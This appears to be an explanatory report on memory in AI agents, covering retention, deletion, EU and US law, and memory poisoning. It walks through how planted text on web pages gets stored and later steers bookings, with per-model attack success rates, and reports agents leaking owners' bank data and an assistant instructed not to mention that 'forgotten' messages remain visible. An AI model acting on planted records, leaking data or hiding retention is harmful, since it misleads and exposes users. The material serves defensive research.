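| Each of three stores that keep the full text | 7 of 15 | 40 of 41 |
| Extracted facts, in the style of Mem0 | 4 of 15 | 38 of 41 |
| Mem0 itself, in a local setup | 3 of 15 | 36 of 41 |

The three full-text stores retrieved their text in different ways but got the same score. They could usually report that a user had deleted something, but not which permissions were current or whether two people's instructions conflicted. The systems that extracted facts did worse because they dropped details such as the permission number.

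The pilot used small models, and the perfect score came from a program that follows the same rules as the test. That score shows that a system can meet the requirements, but not how hard it would be to meet them in a product. The researchers also haven't added the missing fields to an extracted-fact store and rerun the test, so the low scores may reflect missing fields more than a basic weakness of extraction.

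### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some record-keeping, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification and recruitment, and certain systems linked to the product laws in Annex I. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that only books business trips probably isn't.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be designed to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. For remote biometric identification, the log must include, among other things, the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

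Under Article 19, providers must keep automatically generated logs for as long as the system's purpose requires, and for at least six months, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers are the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must keep logs for the same minimum period and monitor the system's operation. Providers and deployers only have to keep logs that are under their control. Financial institutions keep theirs with the records that financial services law already requires.

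None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because technical standards were late. It didn't amend the three articles. Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

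Article 12 describes what a log is for but doesn't specifically require prompts, written reasoning or memory edits, so it's unclear whether the version history of an agent's memory would count as a log. If it does, a deployer that relies on a service with 30-day retention may have to export older versions to keep them for six months. The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly personal data law, provides otherwise.

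## Who can see, keep and delete what an agent stores?

Suppose the employee asks the agent to start the work trip a day early because they have an appointment at an epilepsy clinic in the same city. The agent needs this information to choose a train and a hotel, but the employee's manager doesn't need it. The agent has little use for it after the trip, but by then the harness may have stored it in half a dozen places.

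### One fact, many copies

| Copy | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The employee's message, word for word |
| Log | A search for hotels near the epilepsy clinic |
| Memory entry | "Has epilepsy, sees a specialist every three months" |
| Summary | "Trip starts on Sunday because of a clinic appointment" |
| Search index | The memory entry as a list of numbers, usually stored with its text |
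| Backup | All of the above, as they were last night |

If the employee deletes the conversation, the software removes the transcript or at least stops showing it. The other five copies stay unless a programmer has written code to find and delete them, which requires provenance records linking each copy to the original message. A summary mixes the appointment with prices and train times, so the software has to delete the whole summary or write a new one from a transcript without that message. Operators rarely edit backups, so restoring one brings the fact back unless they keep a separate list of deletions and reapply it after the restore.

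A deleted fact can also survive in a conclusion the agent drew from it. The agent may have worked out from an epilepsy diagnosis that the employee doesn't drive, and stored "never offer a rental car". The booking history shows a hotel beside the clinic every three months. Anyone who reads both can guess the diagnosis, but a search for "epilepsy" finds neither. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) proposes a benchmark for such privacy risks, which stay latent across sessions. Deleting every conclusion isn't ideal, because the employee may still want the agent to leave out rental cars.

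Some agents draw such conclusions on purpose. Meta's personal agent, Muse, updates its files on each user every hour and infers goals the user hasn't stated, according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026). It also keeps files on people the user mentions, including people who don't use Muse. If a colleague told Muse about the employee's appointment and the employee didn't use Muse, the employee would have no account from which to delete that record.

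### When a fact reaches the wrong people

The employee would willingly tell the clinic about the epilepsy, but not the hotel or the finance department. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum uses the term contextual integrity for the idea that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting, including who receives it and for what purpose.

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues turned this idea into *CIMemories* (2025), a test for agents with memory. They gave models detailed profiles of synthetic users and tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which reuses the test, each pairing of a personal detail with a task has a label for whether sharing is appropriate. Sharing medical history in a loan application, for example, counts as a violation. The test covers 147 kinds of detail, according to Pulipaka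 and colleagues.

Mireshghallah and colleagues found violation rates of up to 69% on the leading models of the time. GPT-5's rate was only 0.1% with one task, but its violations accumulated to 9.6% with 40 tasks and 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. The model revealed different details in response to identical prompts, so one test run without violations is weak evidence that an agent will keep a secret over time. Instructions to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, because models tended to share either everything or nothing.

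The labels are open to dispute. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a criticism by Shvartzshnaider and Duddu that much of this research treats contextual integrity as a checklist, even though the norms come from the practices of real communities. A person with epilepsy might want the hotel to know about it in case of a seizure, but under a fixed label that disclosure would count as a leak.

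An agent can avoid every leak by refusing to write anything, so a useful privacy test has to measure helpfulness too. In *HEAMS*, a set of tests by Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), an agent writes a message to someone outside the conversation. Separate judge models check whether the message reveals anything it shouldn't, whether it is helpful, and how much of the permitted information it includes. In their comparison, a memory system could score well on recall and task success but poorly on privacy. Filtering what the agent could retrieve reduced inappropriate disclosure but also made the agent less helpful.

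### The bank balances in Slack

In October 2026, Business Insider reported that a personal agent had posted its owner's bank details to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. The owner was Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, and the agent was Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's AI company. Mac had asked it to review his bank accounts every month, and it posted the very first report to Slack, according to WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*

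The message appeared under Mac's name in a channel for the company's executives. It listed his balances and broke down his spending, including septic tank drains for a home gym (Tangermann, 2026, *Man Says He Was Mortified*). When Mac complained, the bot replied that it would delete the message if it was still up, but his colleagues had already read it.

Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, links the leak to several agents sharing one cloud computer. xAI advertises this sharing among a user's bots as a feature that keeps their work from stalling. The product does separate users from one another. A bot shared by a team keeps separate memories for each person, according to SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026), and someone who receives a copy of a bot never gets the original owner's logins or conversations, according to Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*. But Mac's bank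 accounts and his company's Slack belonged to the same user, so separating users can't stop an agent from moving his private financial data into his workplace.

Goel and colleagues argue that the memory system should control such disclosures, because an agent will use whatever helps it finish its task. A user may also give several agents access to the same memory, and the user's information is then only as safe as the least careful agent keeps it. In Mac's case, a rule attached to the bank data could have limited it to private messages for every bot. The harness would also have to apply that rule to files and outgoing messages, since the balances may never have been in a memory store.

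It can be hard to tell whether an agent's strange message leaks someone's data or is made up. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described problems with Muse. One employee was chatting with Muse about weather for fishing when it also gave the balances of two bank accounts. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse was showing other people's data or inventing it. A member of Meta's AI team attributed the messages to built-in prompts that push Muse to start conversations, which seemed to make it hallucinate. Ma (2026), in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*, treats the hallucinations as confirmed but doesn't say who confirmed them. A log of what the model had read before each message could settle whether the data was leaked or invented.

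In another post, an employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Reuters reproduced this kind of access with help from Signal staff. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications, and on a Mac it used accessibility and screenshot tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Meta says users must grant these permissions, although one employee found notification access switched on by default. Encryption protects a message on its way between phones, but an agent that reads the screen can make a copy that Signal doesn't control.

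People can also expose an agent's records by sharing them. In October, researchers accessed 6,800 conversations that Muse users had shared, some containing internal company documents, and Meta suspended the sharing feature (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*).

### What "forget" leaves behind

Meta told TIME that users can always ask Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. TIME found that this doesn't necessarily erase the messages where the user revealed them. Muse's internal instructions tell it not to mention that these messages may remain visible in the chat.

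A Mila and Mozilla announcement on WebWire mentions an investigation, published the same week as the Slack report, which found that "Forget" in a personal agent hides messages from the user but doesn't erase them. The announcement doesn't name the agent or the publisher. The investigation is probably TIME's article, although in TIME's account the message may stay visible rather than being hidden.

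A deleted memory may come back if the message it came from is still stored. Muse analyses each day's conversations at night, so a later pass that reads the message about the clinic could write the diagnosis down again. ChatGPT's background process and Claude's dreams also draw on past conversations, so they carry a similar risk. To prevent this, the software has to delete the source as well or keep a rule not to save that fact, though the rule itself records that the fact exists.

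The reverse problem occurs when the source is no longer available but the agent still has its copy. In August 2026, Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product, disconnected an assistant called Instinct from her Google account. Three hours later, it summarised her emails. Instinct had kept copies for searching, the most recent from before she disconnected it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675*. Revoking access had stopped Instinct from collecting new emails but had not deleted the copies it already had.

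*One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) cites OpenAI help pages showing that a memory summary can outlast a deleted chat by 30 days. Keeping everything on one's own device doesn't guarantee deletion either. *Researchers develop a new forensic tool that can recover deleted AI chats* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes a tool built at Georgia Tech that recovers deleted conversations from AI apps that run locally.

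Deletion is also hard to test from outside. In HEAMS, each of 100 scenarios introduces a chain of related facts over several sessions. The user then asks the agent to change one fact and delete another, and the researchers ask the same questions before and after these requests. A deletion counts only if the agent gave the fact when first asked, so a system gets no credit for forgetting what it never stored. But a system can pass by keeping the record and no longer revealing it, and the test can't detect a copy in a log or backup.

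HEAMS also tests whether an agent can report what its memory holds on a topic, with sources and dates. This helps users if the agent answers honestly, but an agent with instructions like Muse's could leave out the copy they are asking about. Muse users can check by opening its files, though TIME doubts that most know they can.

### How long services keep data

Anthropic's Managed Agents keep session transcripts until somebody deletes them, so they don't qualify for zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't store prompts and answers after responding. Anthropic makes an exception for Managed Agents that customers host themselves. The service also isn't eligible for use under HIPAA, the American law on health records. That law mainly covers healthcare providers and insurers, so it usually wouldn't apply to an employer's trip agent, even one that stores a diagnosis.

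Dreaming adds more copies. Suppose a developer runs a dream with instructions to leave out health information, and the new memory store no longer mentions epilepsy. The diagnosis is still in the old store and the original session. It may also be in the dream's transcript, which Anthropic archives when the job ends. To remove the diagnosis, the developer has to delete all three.

SpaceXAI's May 2026 terms for business customers generally limit data retention to 30 days after a session ends, with exceptions for law, security and compliance. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* notes that the terms don't establish whether this limit covers Grok Bot, which needs lasting memory to do its job. Gumloop, a service for building agents, has an incognito mode that permanently deletes messages and files after 24 hours, according to its *How Do I Have a Private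 Agent Chat That Isn't Saved?* Users have to switch it on before their first message.

The table shows the retention periods that providers of consumer assistants had published by late 2025, beside the newer terms for agents. Providers may have changed these periods since.

| Service | What it covers | How long |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, late 2025 | Chats the user has deleted | Up to 30 days, longer for legal or security reasons |
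| Claude, late 2025 | Chats the user has deleted | Up to 30 days |
| Claude, late 2025 | Chats the user allows for training | Up to five years |
| Gemini, late 2025 | Saved activity | 18 months by default; users could choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Gemini, late 2025 | Chats that human reviewers had read | Up to three years, even if the user deleted them |
| Claude Managed Agents, 2026 | Session transcripts | Until deleted |
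| SpaceXAI business terms, 2026 | Sessions | Up to 30 days, or one hour with its zero-retention API |
| Gumloop incognito, 2026 | Messages and files | 24 hours |

Two services with a 30-day retention period can keep the same message for very different lengths of time. ChatGPT's period starts when the user deletes the chat, while SpaceXAI's starts when the session ends. If a user sends a message in October and deletes the chat a year later, ChatGPT's rule allows the message to be kept for about 13 months and SpaceXAI's for about one month.

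### The right to erasure

In the European Union, Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep data that identify a person only for as long as its purpose requires. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain cases, for example when the organisation no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws the consent it relied on. The organisation normally has a month to respond. Under Article 19, it must also tell anyone it sent the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

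The employee's diagnosis gets extra protection because Article 9 restricts the use of health data. Conclusions drawn from other data may also be covered. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the article applies to data that reveal sensitive information indirectly. The case concerned officials' declarations of interests, in which a partner's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a list of hotel stays beside an epilepsy clinic could be health data even if no record contains the word "epilepsy".

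The right to erasure has exceptions for data that an organisation must keep under EU or national law, or needs for legal claims. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which could justify keeping a log after the person asks for its deletion, but not keeping the same fact in the agent's memory. Backups are more a practical difficulty than an exception. Britain's data protection regulator, which applies the country's version of the GDPR, accepts that deleted data may remain in a backup until the organisation overwrites it, as long as nobody uses the data in the meantime.

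### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

American courts can require a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were likely to delete those chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete.

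The order covered the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT and most use of OpenAI's API. It didn't apply to customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. A court order can override a company's promise to delete data it has stored.

For Europeans, the order also conflicted with the right to erasure. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU law or a member state's law, so it doesn't cover an American court order. OpenAI could have tried to rely on the exception for legal claims, but that covers only data necessary for the claim, and most people's chats had nothing to do with newspapers.

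In October 2025, Wang ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs, effective 26 September. OpenAI resumed its usual practice of deleting logs within 30 days. It still had to keep the logs it had already preserved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

The dispute then turned to whether OpenAI had to hand over the logs. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld this in January 2026. The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so OpenAI had kept these chats in the ordinary way. Removing names reduces the risk to users, but a chat that mentions an epilepsy clinic, a conference and a job title could still identify the user to a colleague.

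### How long should an agent's records last?

Short retention reduces risk because nobody can leak, misuse or demand a record that no longer exists. An agent with 20 sessions a day has about 600 transcripts in storage if it keeps them for 30 days, and 7,300 if it keeps them for a year. A break-in would expose about twelve times as many transcripts under the one-year policy.

The case for keeping logs for a long time is that people often discover errors late. The finance department may refuse a hotel claim two weeks after the trip, and a developer may need months to notice that an agent has been using the wrong approval limit. METR's investigators could explain the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI still had the agents' transcripts. The log may also be an employee's best evidence if the company accuses them of overspending.

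These arguments concern different parts of the record. To check a claim, the finance department needs the hotel receipt, the dates and the amount, but not the reason the trip began on Sunday. An operator can therefore keep the booking and redact the message about the clinic, preferably before the harness writes the log, so that no mention of the clinic reaches the summary or the backup. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in which safeguards such as anonymisation affected people's judgement more than the recipient's trustworthiness did.

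HEAMS includes a test of whether software obeys an instruction such as "Do not retain the user's health information." It has 96 single facts in twelve categories, and twelve policies that each forbid one category. Every fact is forbidden under one policy and allowed under the other eleven, so a system can't do well by avoiding every topic that sounds sensitive. The score is

balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − share of forbidden facts recalled) + share of permitted facts recalled]

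A system that stores everything and a system that stores nothing both score 50%. Goel and colleagues' filter keeps or drops whole entries, so if one entry contains both the clinic appointment and the need for a late train, it can't keep one without the other. They suggest a later version could redact part of an entry or make it less specific, for example by storing "busy on Monday morning".

When an agent needs the private fact itself, the operator can put it in a separate store that only the booking step can open, and keep it out of the general memory that every agent reads. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking permissions before a memory enters the model's context, based on who will see the output. Once the diagnosis is in the prompt, the operator has to trust the model not to repeat it. Access limits can also apply to the provider. Meta plans to offer encryption that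 would prevent even Meta from reading Muse's data, but had not released it when TIME published its article in October.

An expiry date suits facts that are needed only for a known period. The harness can delete the clinic appointment the day after it takes place, keep the receipts until finance has paid the claim, and keep the preference for trains until the employee changes it. For backups, the operator can encrypt each user's records with a separate key and store the keys outside the backups. Destroying a user's key then makes that user's records unreadable in every backup, but it doesn't remove messages the agent has already posted to Slack.

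## How can a false record planted today steer an agent later?

While planning a trip, the agent reads text by strangers, such as hotel websites, newsletters and emails. Some of it may contain an instruction or a false claim aimed at the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. Without long-term memory, planted text can affect only the current session. In memory poisoning, the agent saves a statement from the text to long-term memory and can retrieve it in later sessions, even if the web page no longer exists.

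### From a web page to a booking

Suppose someone wants the agent to book the Harbour Hotel, which the employee has never mentioned. The attack has four stages:

1. **Reading.** In March, the agent opens a restaurant guide to which someone has added a false claim about the employee's favourite hotel.
2. **Storing.** The memory software saves "prefers the Harbour Hotel" with the employee's real preferences and doesn't record that it came from a web page.
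3. **Retrieving.** In June, the employee asks for a hotel in the same city, and the search returns the note.
4. **Acting.** The agent books the Harbour Hotel, and the employee may assume it was simply the best offer.

The attacker needs no access to the memory store and has nothing more to do after the first stage, but the attack can fail at any stage. If the agent stores the claim 80% of the time, retrieves it for 90% of hotel requests and follows it 70% of the time, the chance of a wrong booking on the next trip is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50%. Once stored, the claim can affect every later trip. If retrieving and following the stored claim are independent from trip to trip, the chance of at least one wrong booking in three trips is about 76%.

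### Early demonstrations

*AgentPoison* (2024) put harmful records directly into an agent's memory and made them surface when a later request contained a chosen trigger. *MINJA* (2025) needed no access to the memory store, because the attacker only sent queries that led the agent to write the harmful records itself. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) object in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that an outsider could rarely reach either the store or the agent.

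But outsiders can supply documents. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content could plant false memories in ChatGPT, and used one to send a user's later conversations to his server. OpenAI blocked that way of sending data out, but outside text could still create memories. In 2025, he planted memories in Google's Gemini through a document, and Google rated the risk as low.

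### How often it works on current agents

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six models with 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. The researchers tuned one reusable piece of hidden text by trial and error, then used it throughout. In some tests the model wrote its own memories, and in others a separate memory manager did. These are the results for 200 false memories meant to change an agent's actions:

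| Model | Stored by the model | Stored by a separate manager | Followed in a related task, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% |

False preferences and beliefs, like the one about the Harbour Hotel, were easier to plant. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. With all the stages combined, a false preference changed the answer to a related request in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the model. Attacks that planted a false memory about actions succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0% of cases. When the later request was unrelated to the planted memory, the attack succeeded in at most 5% of cases.

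The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that live products were vulnerable but doesn't give a typical success rate.

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested newer models in November with simpler attacks. Each model worked through 60 sessions as an office assistant that paid invoices and sent reports. Some of the documents it read contained false details, such as a new bank account for a supplier. Without a defence, the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 93% for the open model Llama 4 Maverick. The share for GPT-6 Luna was 41%.

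Most of the difference arose when the models decided what to save. Llama saved something from every planted document. The other five models saved something from only 34 of 290 documents with blunt commands, but plain statements fooled them more easily. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for instance, saved something from 33 of the 50 plainly worded documents. Motwani didn't adapt the attacks to any model or defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

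How often planted text affects later tasks depends on the memory software as well as the model. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted text in a single tool result and tested five memory systems, all with GPT-5.6 Luna. The text altered about 8% of later tasks with Graphiti or Mem0, and about 21% with A-MEM, which stores linked notes. When another model rewrote the text to suit each system, the rate rose only to 9% for Graphiti, but from 15% to 46% for Letta, the successor to MemGPT. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the planted text in full, but its search returned only short facts without the planted text.

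The attack was weaker when the memory store already held about 50 ordinary conversations. The share of later tasks that planted text altered then ranged from none with Letta to 5.3% with Memora. But because the agent gets many tasks, the attack still altered at least one later task in 45% of runs with Memora.

### What companies have tried

These attacks took place in laboratories or on the researchers' own accounts. The best evidence of attempts on the public comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security team looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. The team found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to write promotional claims into an assistant's memory.

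The prompts were usually behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking it opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request was for a summary, but it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Many used a free tool called CiteMET. Its maker told de Wet (2026), in *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, that the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive.

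Microsoft counted attempts to plant recommendations, but didn't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the claim or whether anyone received a biased recommendation. Its story of a finance chief who picks the wrong supplier is invented. Microsoft reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier in Copilot no longer occur. So there is good evidence that companies try to plant recommendations, but evidence that planted records change what agents do still comes from experiments.

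### How one record becomes many

An agent that acts on a false record may also copy it. After the agent books the Harbour Hotel, the software saves a note about the booking, and the next search may return both the original claim and the note that seems to confirm it. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems. With A-MEM, about 40% of later sessions that retrieved planted text included at least one copy, and 63% did when the attack had been tuned. The researchers suggest that several matching records make a claim look like established practice.

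Consolidation, the background pass that merges and rewrites memories, can make a claim look more reliable by removing its source. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, wrote 350 pairs of conversations. The user stated a fact or wish in one conversation of each pair, while in the other the same claim came only from a tool, a document or the assistant. They had seven models write memories under seven sets of instructions, mostly adapted from real memory products.

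In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model turned at least some outside claims into apparent facts or wishes of the user; the other combination stored no outside claims. On average, the models converted 17.8% of outside claims in this way, kept 8.2% with their source or uncertainty intact, and left out the rest. Much of the apparent safety therefore comes from leaving claims out, which also loses useful facts.

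Consolidation can also remove doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave Mem0 and LangMem, another memory product, a casual remark that a colleague had been promoted. Both always turned it into a flat statement that she had administrator access, while a store that kept the original words never did. Agents then gave her access she shouldn't have had. The same thing happened without an attacker when the promotion had been real but someone had later reversed it.

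If several agents share a store, one false record can reach all of them. The trip agent might save the Harbour Hotel as a preference, and then the expense agent approves its higher price and a colleague's agent books it too. The survey *Always-On Agents* explains that a false record can spread faster than checks on individual agents can contain it, because each agent relies on the shared store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) highlights the step where software promotes a private memory to the shared store, which gives other agents access to evidence collected for a different task. The defence *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) checks records at that step and again at retrieval. It also measures separately whether a bad record stays in the store and whether it reaches a prompt, since a filter can block a record without removing it.

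Private memory stores don't fully prevent this. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines assistants that share no memory and exchange no messages. A false claim can still pass between them when one assistant writes it into a document and a colleague asks another assistant to read the document.

### Refusing to store outside claims

Filters built for prompt injection are bad at keeping false records out of an agent's memory. Torres and colleagues hid claims in emails and calendar invitations, and one trained filter caught none of them. A ChatGPT model told to look for prompt injection caught 85% of the claims worded as commands but only 6% of those worded politely.

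False statements that contain no instructions are even harder to catch. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 of them to the chat histories in a standard memory test. They made up 1.2% of the stored text, and the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%. The memory product, made by Karunanidhi's own company, has a four-stage filter. It had caught 83% of indirect prompt injections but blocked none of the false statements. A filter would have to know the employee's favourite hotel to recognise a false claim about it.

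Developers can instead tell the model not to save memories from outside text. Pulipaka and colleagues found that an automatically refined instruction cut the storage of false preferences to between 0% and 6.2%, depending on the model. When they adapted the attack to this defence, the rate for Kimi K2.6 rose from 6.2% to 64.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still stored no false preferences. The models continued to save memories when users directly asked, but the researchers didn't test how many useful facts from documents the models failed to save.

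A ban on storing outside text could lose a lot of genuine information. In Motwani's simulated office, it would have removed 15 of the 35 genuine details, because those 15 arrived only in outside documents. Some models are already this cautious without being told. GPT-6 Luna, for example, saved none of eight genuine bank accounts from suppliers' documents.

A more selective approach scores each candidate memory. The strictest version by Torres and colleagues uses a checklist covering the source, the potential for harm and conflict with existing memories, and a second model reviews the scores. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of planted claims. With the checklist, three of the four models stored an average of 15%, but the fourth, a small Llama model, stored 77%. Scores for answer accuracy usually fell by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1. However, the attackers in this test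 didn't know about the checklist.

With a read-only store, the agent can use memories but can't add or change them. This suits information that changes rarely and has an owner, such as the company's hotel policy, which the finance department can edit through a separate program. A web page can't make the agent rewrite the policy, although a false document could still mislead the finance department. The agent also can't save the employee's new preferences there, so it needs another store, which can still be attacked. None of these experiments measured the effect of a read-only store.

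### Marking where each record came from

Instead of refusing the claim about the Harbour Hotel, the harness can store it with a label stating that it came from a web page. Motwani compared two versions of this defence. In one, the model saw the labels but could ignore them. In the other, the harness enforced them: no record from outside could trigger a payment or a message until the user had confirmed it. The table shows how many planted items caused a wrong action:

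| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone nearly stopped the attack for four models, but a developer who switches models might lose that protection without noticing. Enforcement works whichever model the agent uses.

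Motwani also measured how enforcement affected requests when nobody was attacking. Every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, down from between 89% and 100% without enforcement. The user had to answer one question or give one confirmation for each of the 15 outside facts the first time an action depended on it, which affected 15 of 105 requests. After that, the harness treated the fact as the user's own. Some facts were lost because unconfirmed records expired after 20 sessions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, lacked a needed detail for 2% of requests, up from none.

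Showing labels without enforcing them hindered the more careful models more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed only 75% of requests without asking the user. The software had merged the user's answers with outside records on the same subject and labelled the result untrusted, so the agent asked for the same details again. Keeping trusted and untrusted records apart prevents this.

Zhan and colleagues found no such drawback. In their full test, labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. But every legitimate task relied on something the user had said directly, so the test couldn't detect the loss of useful facts from other sources. They also found that labels need to be explicit. When a memory's source appeared only in its text, the models still took 40.5% of the forbidden actions, compared with 5.8% when a separate field specified what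 each memory could authorise.

A record's label has to reflect the claim's original source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) passed a false claim through a tool that the agent trusted. The attack always succeeded when the record inherited the tool's trust, and never succeeded when the software traced the claim to its untrusted source. Judging claims by their original source also made the agent ignore a true correction from a source with little trust. The buttons that Microsoft found pose a related problem, because the planted text arrives as the user's own message. A harness that trusts everything in that message would give the planted claim the highest trust, unless it marks text that a link filled in.

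Labels also help with cleaning up. When Motwani withdrew the planted documents at the end of the runs, no planted records remained in the stores with labels. In the stores without labels, between 67% and 93% of the saved planted records remained, because nothing linked them to their source. Motwani didn't measure how many genuine memories were lost along with the planted records.

### Asking the user

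Enforced labels rely on a person to reject false details. In Motwani's tests, the attack's success rate fell to zero for every model when a simulated user never approved a false detail. When the user approved half of the false details they were shown, the rate rose to 15.3% with Llama 4 Maverick and 4.0% with GPT-6.1 Terra. It stayed at zero with both Claude models and Gemini because they never proposed using the planted details.

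The simulated user always knew the right answer. A real employee might remember which hotel they like, but they might check a supplier's bank account number against the same email that contained the false one. Frequent confirmation requests can also teach people to approve without reading. A useful request would therefore show the source, as in "A restaurant guide you opened in March says you prefer the Harbour Hotel. Is that right?"

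### Checking at retrieval

The last chance to stop a false record is when the search returns it. Torres and colleagues had a model screen each retrieved memory for instructions, doubtful sources and conflicts with trusted information. Combined with their strictest checklist, this screening kept the attack's overall success rate below 12% for three models and at about 20% for the small Llama model.

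Karunanidhi tested a cheaper method that ranks trusted sources higher. Leaving out smaller terms, the product gives each memory the score

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside text. An outside record therefore ranks above one of the user's if its advantage in similarity is greater than

(wₜ × 0.7) / wₛ

With the product's default weights, wₛ = 0.60 and wₜ = 0.15, this threshold is 0.175. The false statements reused the wording of likely questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so they still ranked higher. Accuracy was 31.7% with the ranking and 30.0% without it. Raising wₜ to 0.35 and lowering wₛ to 0.45 raised the threshold to 0.54, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%.

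The stronger setting can keep correct records out of the search results. In a test without any attack, Karunanidhi marked the records that contained the right answers as outside text. The search then returned none of them, and accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many results may come from outside sources, so that outside records neither crowd out the user's records nor disappear completely, but hasn't built this.

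Agents can also check an important memory against a second source. Kwon found that telling agents to distrust their memory stopped the wrong decisions, but only because the agents passed every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When they could also consult a reliable staff directory, the three models in that test made every decision correctly without passing any to a person. In the Harbour Hotel case, the agent could check the company's booking records to see where the employee has stayed. It shouldn't rely on its own notes for this, because they may already contain a booking that the false record caused.
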